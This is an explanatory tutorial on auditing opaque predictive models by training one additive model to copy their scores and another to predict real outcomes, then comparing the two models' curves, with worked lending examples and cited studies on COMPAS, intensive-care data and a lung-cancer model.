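# Auditing a black-box model by distilling it into a generalized additive model

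## What the audit asks and what it needs

A distill-and-compare audit examines a predictive model without access to its internals. The auditor trains one simple, readable model to copy the audited model's predictions and a second of the same kind to predict the actual outcomes, then compares the two feature by feature. Differences between them point to behaviour that the recorded outcomes may not support.

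A lender might give every loan applicant a risk score from 0 to 100 and keep the formula secret. The auditor has only a table of past loans, because the lender will not score any further applicants, real or invented. Each row lists some facts from the application (age, income, debts, length of credit history, district), the score, and whether the borrower later defaulted. The auditor wants to know how the score depends on, say, age, and whether the defaults justify that dependence.

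### The terms

The lender's score is the black-box model, a model whose workings are either secret or too complex to understand. The table is the audit data. It does not have to contain the loans the lender used to build the score. It may lack features the lender used and include others, such as race, that the lender left out.

Both of the auditor's own models are generalized additive models, or GAMs. A GAM computes a prediction as a constant plus one separate function of each feature:

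f(x) = β₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the features of one case, β₀ is the constant, and each h is a shape function, a curve showing how much one feature adds to the score at each of its values. If the curve for age is at +6 for a 21-year-old and −2 for a 45-year-old, the younger applicant scores 8 points higher than the older one with the same income, debts and history. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) introduced this class of models as a more flexible form of linear regression, which requires every h to be a straight line.

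For a yes/no outcome such as default, the sum gives the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of its absence. A default probability of 20% means log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds raises a probability of 20% to about 29% and a probability of 50% to about 62%, so effects that add up in log-odds do not add up in percentage points.

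A sum of curves cannot express an interaction, an effect of two or more features together that no sum of separate effects reproduces. Suppose heavy debt adds 10 points for applicants with low incomes and nothing for everyone else. No curve for debt plus a curve for income gives that result. Because plain GAMs lose accuracy in such cases, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added functions of a small number of selected pairs:

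f(x) = β₀ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The second sum runs over only the selected pairs. Each pair function is a surface, so the auditor can still read it as a heat map.

The usual measure of how closely a copy matches a numerical score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. If the copy is off by 1 point on one loan and 7 on another, the RMSE is 5, higher than the average error of 4, because squaring gives large errors more weight. R-squared is the share of the variance in the scores that the copy reproduces, and it equals 1 for a perfect copy. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, fitted a 42-term model with only two interactions to each of 32 stroke-outcome models. The copies reached a mean R-squared of 0.959 on the log-odds, which leaves about 4% of the variance unexplained on average.

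Yes/no outcomes need a different measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn defaulter above a randomly drawn borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The eight unaltered stroke models in the same study had AUCs of 0.789 to 0.794, so each ranked a patient with the bad outcome above a patient without it in about 79 of 100 pairs.

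### From compressing models to reading them

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a large one, the teacher. It began as a way to save memory and computing time. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, often predicts better than any single member but is slow and bulky. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles into small, fast models, usually with no significant loss of performance. Some of their small networks had a thousandth of the parameters and were often just as accurate. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes a procedure in which the large model scores unlabeled cases and the small model is trained on those scores instead of on real outcomes.

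Ba and Caruana call the student a mimic model and point out that a perfect one makes exactly the same mistakes as the original. Those mistakes are a tolerable side effect in compression, but an audit needs them reproduced, because the auditor is looking for the lender's errors and would miss any that the copy corrected.

Researchers copied models to understand them before they copied them for compression. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, turned neural networks into decision trees, which lead each case through a series of questions to a prediction. Their program, TREPAN, considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. When there were too few real cases, it generated artificial ones and ran the network on them. On records of 303 heart patients, the tree's fidelity, or agreement with the black-box model, was 94.1%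 on the test cases. Its accuracy, or agreement with the actual diagnoses, was 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a conventional tree that learned directly from the diagnoses. A copy can have high fidelity but low accuracy if the original model is inaccurate.

The trade-off between fidelity and simplicity is similar for every form of student. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) expresses it as choosing, from a class of readable models, the model g that minimizes L(g, b) + λR(g). L measures how far g departs from the black-box model b, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much weight simplicity gets relative to fidelity.

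GAMs were adopted late for this role. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Transparent Model Distillation*, trained GAMs with pair terms to copy neural networks and called their mixed results inconclusive. On two yes/no tasks, the copies predicted about as well as the networks. The AUC for spotting used cars that were bad buys was 0.70 for the copy and 0.68 for the network, and the AUC for classifying adults by income was 0.90 for both. The copies did worse on numerical targets. For counts of hired bicycles, the copy's RMSE was 0.68 and the network's was 0.43. A GAM can therefore be a good copy, but an auditor has to measure how good it is in each case.

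### The second model and the central inference

A mimic model alone shows how the lender's score behaves, but not whether that behaviour has a basis. If its curve for age climbs steeply below 25, that may be because young borrowers really do default more often. For comparison, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, trained a second GAM, the outcome model, on the same cases and features, with the recorded outcome as its target instead of the score. The final version of their work, from 2018, named the method Distill-and-Compare.

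They compare this audit with two alternatives. An auditor might try to reverse-engineer the score, but without the lender's data and full list of features, the auditor can't tell how close the result is to the original. The auditor could also remove a sensitive feature, such as race, from a model of the outcomes and see what changes, but must know beforehand which feature to suspect. Comparing two sets of curves doesn't require that knowledge, because an odd jump in the curve for length of credit history is as visible as one in the curve for age.

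If both models show the same climb below 25, the data can account for it, since a lender fitting a score to similar loans would have arrived at something like it. If only the mimic model shows the climb, the recorded defaults do not support it, and it needs another explanation. The lender may have written in a penalty for youth by hand, or fitted the score to loans from earlier years, when young borrowers did default more. Age may be standing in for a feature that the lender has and the table lacks. The mimic model may copy the score badly at those ages, or the table may hold so few young borrowers that the gap is due to chance. The comparison alone does not show which of these explanations is right. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, describe the explanation that a distilled model gives as a hypothesis about the original, and a difference between the two models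 has the same status.

Differences in the other direction also matter. If defaults rise sharply above some level of debt but the mimic model's curve stays flat there, the score does not reflect a risk present in the data, which favors heavily indebted applicants at the expense of everyone else.

However, agreement between the curves does not show that the lender's score is unbiased, because a bias in the recorded outcomes can enter both models. Suppose the lender's staff record a late loan as a default after 30 days in one district and after 90 days everywhere else. This raises the district's recorded default rate. The outcome model and a score that the lender fitted to the same kind of records will both show extra risk for the district, so the difference between them will be close to zero and the audit will miss the bias.

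Tan and colleagues expect racial bias to be mainly in the outcomes from which a model learns. They argue that leaving race out of a credit model does not remove this bias, because income, education and other features that correlate with race can reintroduce it. They therefore include race and sex as features in both GAMs even when the black-box model does not use them. A non-zero curve for race in the mimic model then means that scores differ by race after allowing for the other features in the table, but it does not show that the black-box model used race as an input.

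### Why both models are additive

The comparison works because the difference between two additive models is itself additive. Write m for the mimic model and r for the model of the real outcomes, with m₁ and r₁ for their shape functions for the first feature, and so on:

m(x) − r(x) = (m₀ − r₀) + (m₁(x₁) − r₁(x₁)) + … + (mₚ(xₚ) − rₚ(xₚ))

Apart from the constants, each bracket depends on a single feature. The bracket for age is the difference curve for age, which the auditor can plot to see at which ages it differs from zero. The auditor can subtract the surfaces for pair terms in the same way, provided that both models contain the same pairs.

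The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same units, so a raw score in points can't be compared directly with an outcome in log-odds. The curves also need a common zero, because, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) notes, adding any amount to a shape function and subtracting it from the constant doesn't change any prediction. The usual remedy is to shift each curve so that it averages zero over the cases.

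Decision trees cannot be subtracted feature by feature like this. One tree might split on income first and on age only for the poorer applicants, while the other might start with debts and reach age by a different route. Subtracting their predictions gives a new function of all the features at once, with no separate part for age. Trees are also unstable, as Tan and colleagues stress, so any account of a single feature's contribution is unstable too. A random forest combines many trees and predicts better, but it is even harder to interpret. One can subtract two forests' average curves for each feature, but these curves are summaries and need not add up to the forests' predictions. Tan and colleagues also had no way to characterize the uncertainty of such a difference. Linear models can be subtracted feature by feature, but a straight line for age cannot show a penalty that applies only below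 25.

The two models should also be of the same kind. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) replicates an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by The Markup, a news organization, using several kinds of mimic model. Random forests and logistic regressions ranked different features as the most important, even though they described the same recommendations. An auditor who used a forest for the score and a GAM for the outcomes would therefore find differences even where the score followed the outcomes exactly.

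Using GAMs on both sides removes that source of disagreement, but some arbitrariness remains. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) explain in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that no single additive description of a black-box model is the right one when the model contains interactions or its features correlate.

### What the auditor can get hold of

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. An auditor with scored cases but no outcomes can fit the mimic model, measure its fidelity and read its curves, but cannot fit an outcome model. Without that model there is no difference curve, so a steep climb below 25 stays ambiguous. Scored cases without outcomes can still be of some use alongside cases that have both. In auditing COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, Tan and colleagues found 3,000 people with scores but no recorded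 outcome and added them to the mimic model's training data only. This reduced the RMSE marginally, from 2.0 to 1.98 on a scale of 1 to 10.

The method was designed for data that include both scores and outcomes. With both, the auditor can fit the outcome model, plot the difference curves and test whether a difference exceeds chance. The auditor can also check for missing features, because a feature that is relevant to both the score and the outcome but absent from the table tends to make the two models err on the same cases. The audit is limited to the kinds of cases in the table. If the table holds almost no young applicants with high incomes, the audit can show little about them. In the lender's case, rejected applicants are a particular gap because they have scores but no record of repaying a loan they never received.

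Free querying means the auditor can submit any case, including an invented one, and get a score back. TREPAN relied on this, and so did Liu and Yang's auditor, a language model with a tool that returned only the stroke models' predictions. The auditor can use queries to create as many training cases for the mimic model as they want. They can also test a suspicion on the black-box model itself by changing only the ages of a few hundred real applicants and checking whether the scores move as the mimic model's curve predicts. Averaging the new scores at each age gives the partial dependence, a curve that comes directly from the black-box model.

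Queries return only scores, though, not outcomes. An auditor with unlimited queries but no record of who defaulted can measure very precisely how much the score penalizes young borrowers, but cannot fit the outcome model needed to check whether they default more often.

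## Fitting the mimic model and the outcome model

Fitting the two models is routine, but the choices around it can produce differences between their curves that are unrelated to the black-box model. The auditor chooses the cases and features, converts the black-box score to the outcome model's scale, fits both models on the same data splits, and adds pairwise interaction terms if single-feature terms alone miss too much.

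### Choosing cases and features

Both models should use the same rows and columns. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) requires this so that differences between samples cannot explain differences between the curves. If the mimic model were fitted to loans from 2015 to 2020 and the outcome model only to those from 2015 to 2017, a gap between the curves at age 22 might reflect a change in who applied.

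Cases with scores but no outcomes can train only the mimic model, so using them means the two models are no longer fitted to the same data. These extra cases may also add little. When Tan and colleagues cut the training data for their COMPAS mimic model to 1,000 people, its RMSE rose only from 2.0 to 2.1. This is one example, though, and missing features probably limited that fit more than sample size did. A cautious auditor subtracts only curves fitted to cases with both scores and outcomes, then refits the mimic model with the extra cases to see whether its curves change.

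An auditor who can query the black-box model can also invent cases for training the mimic model. The fit minimizes the average error over the training cases, so the mimic model follows the black-box model most closely where those cases are dense. Drawing every feature independently would produce 21-year-olds with 20 years of credit history. The lender never sees such people, and fitting their scores would make the mimic model match the black-box model less closely on real applicants. Starting from real rows and changing one or two features by plausible amounts is safer.

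The columns should cover everything the lender could have known about an applicant at the time of scoring, whether or not the lender used it. They should exclude anything the lender derived from the score. If the lender sets the interest rate from the score and the table includes that rate, the mimic model can reproduce the score from the rate alone, and its curves for age and income will be nearly flat.

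The columns should also include protected features such as race and sex. Without them, as Tan and colleagues point out, any racial difference in the scores spreads over the correlated features, where it is harder to detect. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) removed race from a GAM that predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data. Overall loss rose by only 0.1%, but loss for Asian defendants rose by 6%. The second figure is rough because the data included only 31 Asian defendants, but it shows that omitting a feature can barely change the overall error while raising it much more for one group.

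Once the table is final, the auditor divides its rows into a training set, a validation set for deciding when to stop fitting, and a test set held back from both models until the end. Chang and colleagues put 70% of the cases in the training set and 15% in each of the other two, and repeated the division five times. In an audit, both models should use the same divisions.

### The two losses

Write S(x) for the black-box model's score for case x, m(x) for the mimic model's prediction and T for the number of training cases. The mimic model minimizes the mean squared error against the score:

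L(mimic) = (1/T) Σ (S(xₜ) − m(xₜ))²

For the outcome model, let y be 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The model's sum of curves, r(x), is a log-odds, which gives a default probability p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−r(x))). The outcome model minimizes the log loss:

L(outcome) = −(1/T) Σ [yₜ ln p(xₜ) + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − p(xₜ))]

*Distill-and-Compare* prints this formula without the leading minus sign, which is needed for lower values to be better. Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each borrower. A predicted default probability of 20% gives a loss of 0.22 if the borrower repays and 1.61 if the borrower defaults. A prediction of 1% gives a loss of 4.61 if the borrower defaults, so confident mistakes increase the loss heavily.

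The black-box scores used to fit the mimic model carry more information than the outcomes used to fit the outcome model. Two borrowers who both repaid have the same outcome, 0, but can have different scores, such as 58 and 63. Estimating the outcome model's curve precisely at a given age therefore usually takes many more cases than estimating the mimic model's.

If the black-box model returns a probability, the auditor should convert it to log-odds before fitting the mimic model, because a sum of curves can take any value but a probability must lie between 0 and 1. More importantly, the conversion avoids false interactions. Suppose the black-box model adds 1 to the log-odds of every applicant under 25. That raises a default probability of 10% by 13 percentage points, but one of 50% by 23. A mimic model fitted to probabilities would therefore need an interaction between age and every other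 source of risk, while one fitted to log-odds needs only a step of 1 in the curve for age.

Squared error on probabilities also gives little weight to differences among low-risk cases. An applicant with a 1% probability of default is ten times as likely to default as one with a 0.1% probability, but confusing the two barely increases a copy's error because the probabilities are less than one percentage point apart. In log-odds they are 2.3 apart. However, 0.001% and 0.01% are also 2.3 apart in log-odds, and that difference rarely matters. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have no finite log-odds. The auditor can deal with both problems by limiting the probabilities to a range, for example 0.1% to 99.9%.

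Some black-box models return only a decision, such as approve or reject. The auditor then has no log-odds to copy, so they fit the mimic model to the decisions using the log loss.

### Putting the score on the outcome's scale

Many scores are not probabilities. The lender's score runs from 0 to 100, and the auditor does not know in advance how it relates to default risk. To find out, the auditor groups the loans by score, computes each group's default rate, converts the rates to log-odds and plots them against the score. If the plot is a straight line, each additional score point corresponds to the same change in log-odds anywhere on the scale.

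Tan and colleagues made this plot for four scores. The line was nearly straight for COMPAS and for a simple score for weapon possession based on police stops in New York. The Chicago Police score, which runs from 0 to 500, estimates a person's risk of involvement in a shooting as victim or offender. The observed risk was almost flat up to a score of about 350 and then rose sharply. The risk rating of Lending Club, an online lender, was also nonlinearly related to defaults.

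They suggest two explanations for a bend. The score may have matched the outcomes in the data used to build it, while the audit data come from a different population or period. Or its makers may have deliberately rescaled it, compressing the range where small differences do not matter to users and stretching the range where they do.

Either way, the remedy is to transform the score before fitting the mimic model. Tan and colleagues assume that risk should never fall as the score rises, and they learn a nonlinear, non-decreasing transformation that makes the score linearly related to the log-odds of the outcome. Their method resembles isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function closest to the data. Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and merges neighboring groups wherever the event rate falls as the score rises, until no falls remain.

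The table below gives invented default rates for two lenders. Risk is linear in the first lender's score and nonlinear in the second's.

| Score | Straight: default rate | Straight: log-odds | Bent: default rate | Bent: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7% | −3.0 | 9% | −2.31 |
| 40 | 10.0% | −2.2 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 60 | 19.8% | −1.4 | 11% | −2.09 |
| 80 | 35.4% | −0.6 | 35% | −0.62 |

For the second lender, raising the score from 20 to 40 adds 0.11 to the log-odds, while raising it from 60 to 80 adds 1.47, about 13 times as much. A mimic model fitted to the raw score would treat both increases as equal. It would also need interactions unrelated to how the lender weighs risk, because the same increase in log-odds corresponds to many points at the bottom of the scale and few near the top. The transformation converts a score of 20 to −2.31 and a score of 80 to −0.62, and the mimic model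 is fitted to these values.

The first lender's score needs no straightening, but it is in points, while the outcome model is in log-odds. Each point is worth 0.8/20 = 0.04 in log-odds. Suppose the mimic model's curve for age is at +6 points for a 21-year-old and −2 for a 45-year-old, and the outcome model's curve is at +0.20 and −0.05 in log-odds. Subtracting these directly would give +5.8 and −1.95, which are meaningless. Multiplying the mimic model's curve by 0.04 gives +0.24 and −0.08, so the difference curve is at +0.04 and −0.03. The gap between the two ages is 0.32 in the score and 0.25 in the defaults, so the lender penalizes youth slightly more than the defaults support.

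In general, if the log-odds of default are a + b·S for a score S, the rescaled mimic model is

a + b·m(x) = (a + b·m₀) + b·m₁(x₁) + … + b·mₚ(xₚ)

The intercept a changes only the constant, while the slope b multiplies every curve. Tan and colleagues left COMPAS and the weapon score untransformed because both were already linearly related to outcomes. A linear relation is enough for copying the score, but subtracting the mimic model's curves from the outcome model's also requires the slope.

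Calibration can hide one fault and create the appearance of others. If the lender overstates the risk of everyone with a high score, calibration corrects this before the models are compared, so the auditor has to look for it in the plot of default rates against scores. The slope of the calibration curve also depends on how well the score predicts default. Suppose half the variance in a score comes from a penalty unrelated to default. The log-odds of default then rise only about half as steeply with the score as they would without the penalty. Calibration therefore shrinks every curve in the mimic model by about half, including those for features that the lender weighs correctly. If many of the mimic model's curves are flatter than the outcome model's by a similar factor, the calibration slope is a more likely cause than many separate faults.

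### Boosted trees

The audits in *Distill-and-Compare* fitted the curves with ensembles of short decision trees. The best-known program of this kind is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as part of a free software package. Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the algorithm:

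1. Sort each continuous feature into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of cases. Set every curve to zero in every bin.
2. Compute the residual for each case, which is the target minus the current prediction.
3. Fit a short tree to the residuals using one feature only, say age. The tree divides the age bins into two or three groups.
4. Multiply the average residual in each group by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add the result to the age curve in every bin of that group.
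5. Recompute the residuals and do the same for the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first, and continue for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

No tree uses more than one feature, so the sum of all the trees cannot contain an interaction. The trees for age add up to one number per age bin, and these numbers make up the shape function for age. To predict a score, the program looks up one number for each feature and adds them to the constant.

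Suppose applicants under 25 score 10 points more than the constant predicts, and no other feature accounts for the excess. The first tree for age adds 0.1 points to the curve below 25. That leaves a residual of 9.9, so the next visit adds 0.099. The curve reaches 6.3 points after 100 visits and 9.5 after 300. The steps are small so that the order of the features does not matter. If a short credit history explains the same excess equally well, the excess is split between the two features' curves, whereas with a learning rate of 1 it would all go to the feature fitted first.

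For the outcome model, the residual is the outcome minus the predicted probability. A borrower with a predicted default probability of 20% has a residual of 0.8 if they default and −0.2 if they repay. The trees build up a curve in log-odds.

Fitting stops when the validation error stops falling. Chang and colleagues, for example, stopped once 50 further trees had brought no improvement. The program then repeats the procedure on other random splits of the training data and averages the curves bin by bin. Averaging removes much of the noise that any single fit picks up from its sample, and the spread among the fits later helps the auditor judge which differences are larger than chance would explain.

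Taking the features in turn, as cyclic boosting does, matters for an audit. Ordinary boosting is greedy, so at each step it picks whichever feature reduces the error most. Chang and colleagues compared the two on the COMPAS data, again predicting reoffending. The greedy version showed little or no effect of race and sex, while the cyclic version showed much larger effects. Yet their AUCs were 74.5% and 74.3%, and the greedy version's overall loss was only 0.5% higher. Nobody knows which set of curves is closer to the truth. But in the greedy version, stronger, correlated features can absorb an effect of race, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that there is none.

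An auditor should therefore check the software's settings instead of accepting its defaults. InterpretML's documentation lists a greedy ratio of 10 for its regression model, which means ten greedy steps for each cyclic one. The defaults also differ between the audit's two models, because the mimic model is a regression and the outcome model a classification. InterpretML recommends a learning rate of 0.04 for regression and 0.015 for classification. It also sets 500 smoothing rounds for regression and 75 for classification; these early, heavily restrained rounds give each curve a smooth base. These settings alone could produce part of a difference curve. The auditor can test for this by refitting both models with matched settings and checking whether the difference remains.

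### Penalized splines

The older way to fit a GAM is with splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. The program writes each shape function as a weighted sum of fixed, overlapping bumps, the basis functions:

h(z) = c₁B₁(z) + c₂B₂(z) + … + c_K B_K(z)

Fitting the curve means choosing the weights c. As *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) explains, two settings control its flexibility. They are the number of basis functions, K, and a penalty constant, λ. With many basis functions and no penalty, the curve would bend to follow every accident of the sample. The mimic model therefore minimizes the squared error plus a charge for curvature:

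Σ (S(xₜ) − m(xₜ))² + Σ λⱼ ∫ hⱼ″(z)² dz

The second derivative, h″, measures how sharply the curve bends at each point. A straight line has a second derivative of zero, so its penalty is zero. As λ grows, the curve approaches a straight line, and as λ shrinks toward zero, the curve follows the data more closely. The outcome model uses the same penalty but replaces the squared error with the log loss.

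The usual way to choose λ is generalized cross-validation, which estimates from a single fit how well the model would predict cases left out of it. For squared error, the program picks the λ that minimizes

n · RSS / (n − d)²

where n is the number of cases, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and d is the effective number of parameters, a measure of how freely the curves can bend. A more flexible curve lowers RSS but raises d, which shrinks the denominator, so extra flexibility has to pay for itself. Chang and colleagues chose their penalties this way, with up to 50 knots per curve.

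Choosing the smoothing penalty λ separately for each model can produce a false difference in an audit. Outcomes are noisier than scores, so the outcome model usually gets a heavier penalty and smoother curves. Suppose default risk drops sharply at age 25 and the lender's score reproduces the drop. The mimic model may show the drop while the outcome model smooths it away, so the drop will seem to exist only in the lender's score and not in actual risk. Refitting both models with the same effective number of parameters for age is a simple check.

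### Jumps and thin data

Trees and splines often predict equally well but draw different curves, so an auditor cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Across ten data sets, Chang and colleagues found an average AUC of 86.6% for tree-based Explainable Boosting Machines and 86.5% for splines. The two also performed alike as copies of neural networks. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan and colleagues report an RMSE of 0.98 for both on bicycle rentals, and of 2.35 for trees and 2.34 for splines on a loan risk score.

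Boosted trees and splines disagree most clearly at jumps. Chang and colleagues fitted both to the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. One feature, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Staff usually do not measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The trees showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at 332, the value assigned to these healthier patients. The spline could not follow the drop, which distorted its curve between 300 and 600 and made it understate the risk of patients in that range. The trees also found dips in risk at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. The spline smoothed over these dips.

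Trees can also produce jumps that are not in the true curve. In a simulation where the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based models showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175.

Chang and colleagues recommend trees overall, but their simulations support this only weakly. They generated outcomes from five kinds of known curves and scored each learner on how well it recovered the curves in its worst case, from 0 for the worst learner to 100 for the best. Explainable Boosting Machines averaged 38.1 and splines 35.1, but splines did better on the intensive-care data, at 72.7 against 61.2. Another tree-based program, XGBoost restricted to one split per tree, averaged 52.2, so the choice of tree program mattered more than the choice between trees and splines.

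Splines and tree-based learners make different errors where cases are few. A spline continues the trend from the neighboring region, and Chang and colleagues found this extrapolation overconfident. If default risk falls between ages 50 and 65, a spline may continue the decline to age 85 based on only a dozen borrowers. A tree-based curve is flat within each bin and beyond its last split, so it does not extrapolate a trend, but it can give an 85-year-old the same value as a 68-year-old because both fall in the last bin.

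Boosted trees are a better first choice than splines for most audits, because hand-written rules tend to use thresholds. A penalty that starts at exactly 25 appears as a step in a tree-based curve, but a spline smooths it into a ramp. The auditor can use splines to check gradual trends, and should distrust any step whose position shifts between resamples.

### Adding pair terms

A sum of one-feature curves may leave out important interactions. With 40 features there are 780 possible pairs, too many to fit in full or to read. Lou and colleagues devised FAST, which ranks the pairs with little computation. It first fits the one-feature curves and takes the residuals. For each pair, it splits each feature in two, which divides the cases into four groups, and fits a constant to the residuals in each group. The pairs that reduce the error most rank highest.

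Suppose the lender adds 10 points for heavy debt only when an applicant's income is low, and the four combinations of high or low debt and income are equally common. The true additions are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The best sum of two separate effects gives −2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, so it misses by 2.5 points in every group. Fitting a constant to each group removes all of that error, so FAST ranks the pair of debt and income high. FAST would work less well on an interaction that changes direction several times across a feature's range, because four groups are too coarse to show it.

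For each of the top pairs, the program then fits a full surface to what the one-feature curves left unexplained. How much this helps depends on the black-box model. Tan and colleagues fitted tree-based GAMs to neural networks and tested the copies against the real targets. Adding pair terms cut the RMSE from 0.98 to 0.60 for bicycle rentals and from 2.35 to 2.13 for the loan score. On a credit data set from the scoring company FICO, adding pair terms raised the AUC only from 79.42% to 79.44%.

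The two models need the same pairs, so the auditor can rank interactions on both the scores and the defaults, and give both models every pair near the top of either list. InterpretML's *measure_interactions*, for instance, returns the ranked pairs and their strengths. Ranking only on the scores would miss interactions that affect defaults but that the lender ignores, while ranking only on defaults would miss interactions that the lender introduced into the scores.

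*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) describes TabDistill, a method that looks for interactions in the predictions of a tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. TabDistill applies one such model, TabPFN, to the data set. For each case, a second program, SPEX, masks different combinations of features, records how the prediction changes, and identifies which groups of features act together. TabDistill counts how often each group appears across the cases and passes the most frequent ones to an Explainable Boosting Machine. Unlike FAST, it can find groups of three features.

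Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than 10 features. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of which were versions of TabDistill. When the GAM could include only one interaction, TabDistill's average rank by absolute error on the regression tasks was 1.82, compared with 3.56 for FAST. With eight interactions the ranks were closer, at 4.23 and 4.91, presumably because a longer list is more likely to include the important interactions whichever method chooses them. In classification, TabDistill ranked best on accuracy for every number of interactions, but FAST had the better average rank by AUC when the model included five or six.

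TabDistill's choices were also more stable than FAST's. Each method selected eight interactions using 300 cases and again using 500. TabDistill's two lists shared 88% of their interactions, while FAST's shared 59%.

These results do not yet make TabDistill the standard choice for an audit. Average ranks do not show how large the gains were, and the data sets were much smaller than most audit data. The authors warn that the search is slow on large tables and that the foundation model's errors can carry over into the list of interactions. They tested how well the interactions helped to predict outcomes, but an auditor also needs the interactions in the black-box model's scores. Fitting the foundation model to those scores would be a natural extension. A three-feature term is also harder to read, since the auditor needs a separate heat map for each level of the third feature. In a test on prices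 of used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill found a plausible three-feature term, in which the geographic pattern of prices differed between sport and non-sport models.

### Images and text

To fit a useful GAM to a model that reads images or text, the auditor first has to define features that people understand and record them in the same way for every case. A curve for the brightness of a single pixel is no use to the auditor. If a lender's model read applicants' letters, the features might be the length of the letter, the number of spelling mistakes and whether the letter mentions a lost job. The mimic model can then show only how the score varies with those features. The effect of any cue that nobody recorded ends up in the error or in the curve of a correlated feature.

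Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Sybil*, took this approach with Sybil, a neural network that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from a single CT scan. Their features were the lung nodules in the scan, small growths that radiologists treat as the main warning sign. A generative model replaced chosen nodules with realistic healthy tissue. Two radiologists who tried to tell real tissue from synthetic in 40 samples did no better than chance. For a scan with N nodules, the authors ran Sybil on all 2ᴺ combinations of nodules kept and removed, and described its log-odds as

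μ + Σ φᵢnᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ

Here nᵢ is 1 if nodule i is present and 0 if not, μ is the log-odds for the scan without nodules, φᵢ is the effect of nodule i, and φᵢⱼ is the extra effect of nodules i and j together. The single-nodule effects alone gave an R-squared close to 1 for most scans, and adding the pair terms did the same for nearly all the rest.

A high R-squared is weaker evidence for scans with few nodules. A scan with one nodule gives two predictions, and the formula has two terms to fit them, so the fit is perfect whatever Sybil predicts. The same is true of scans with two nodules once the formula includes their pair term. Only scans with three or more nodules can test whether pair terms are enough to capture Sybil's predictions.

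The audit did find faults in Sybil. When Sobieski and colleagues inserted nodules at many positions, Sybil responded less to malignant ones near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually arises. In one healthy patient, half of the predicted risk came from two electrodes stuck to the chest. A list of nodules could not have revealed the electrodes. Sobieski and colleagues found them by removing the regions that Sybil's attention mechanism weighted most heavily, and an auditor who sees only scores has no access to that mechanism.

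Their audit also differs from distill-and-compare because it describes one scan at a time and has no outcome model. To check a nodule's effect on the score against the real risk, the auditor would need to fit both GAMs to a table of many patients with known diagnoses. The table would list each patient's age, smoking history, and the size, density and position of their largest nodule.

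## Measuring how closely the copy matches the original

An auditor can rely on a difference curve only where the mimic model reproduces the black-box model's scores. If the mimic gives 21-year-olds 6 points more than the lender's model does, the difference curve will show a penalty for youth that came from the fitting, not the lender's model. The auditor therefore measures fidelity, first over all cases and then within each group, before interpreting any curve.

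### Fidelity and accuracy

The auditor measures fidelity on the test set, because a flexible copy can memorize the scores in its training set. For a numerical score, the measure is either the RMSE between the black-box score S(x) and the mimic model's prediction m(x), or the R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ (S(xᵢ) − m(xᵢ))² / Σ (S(xᵢ) − S̄)²

The sums run over the test cases, and S̄ is the average score. If the black-box model returns only decisions, fidelity is the share of test cases on which the copy makes the same decision.

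Accuracy uses the same kind of formula as fidelity, but with the real outcome in place of the score, and the two can differ widely. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 cases from a known formula without interactions and trained a small neural network on them. The network learned the formula poorly, with an RMSE of 0.46. A GAM trained directly on the same data had an RMSE of 0.02, so a sum of curves could express the formula well. A GAM trained on the network's outputs had an RMSE of 0.46 against the true values, the same as the network. In an earlier version of the experiment, in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) compared the copy with the small network itself and found an RMSE of only 0.14, which shows that the copy was inaccurate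 because it closely matched an inaccurate network.

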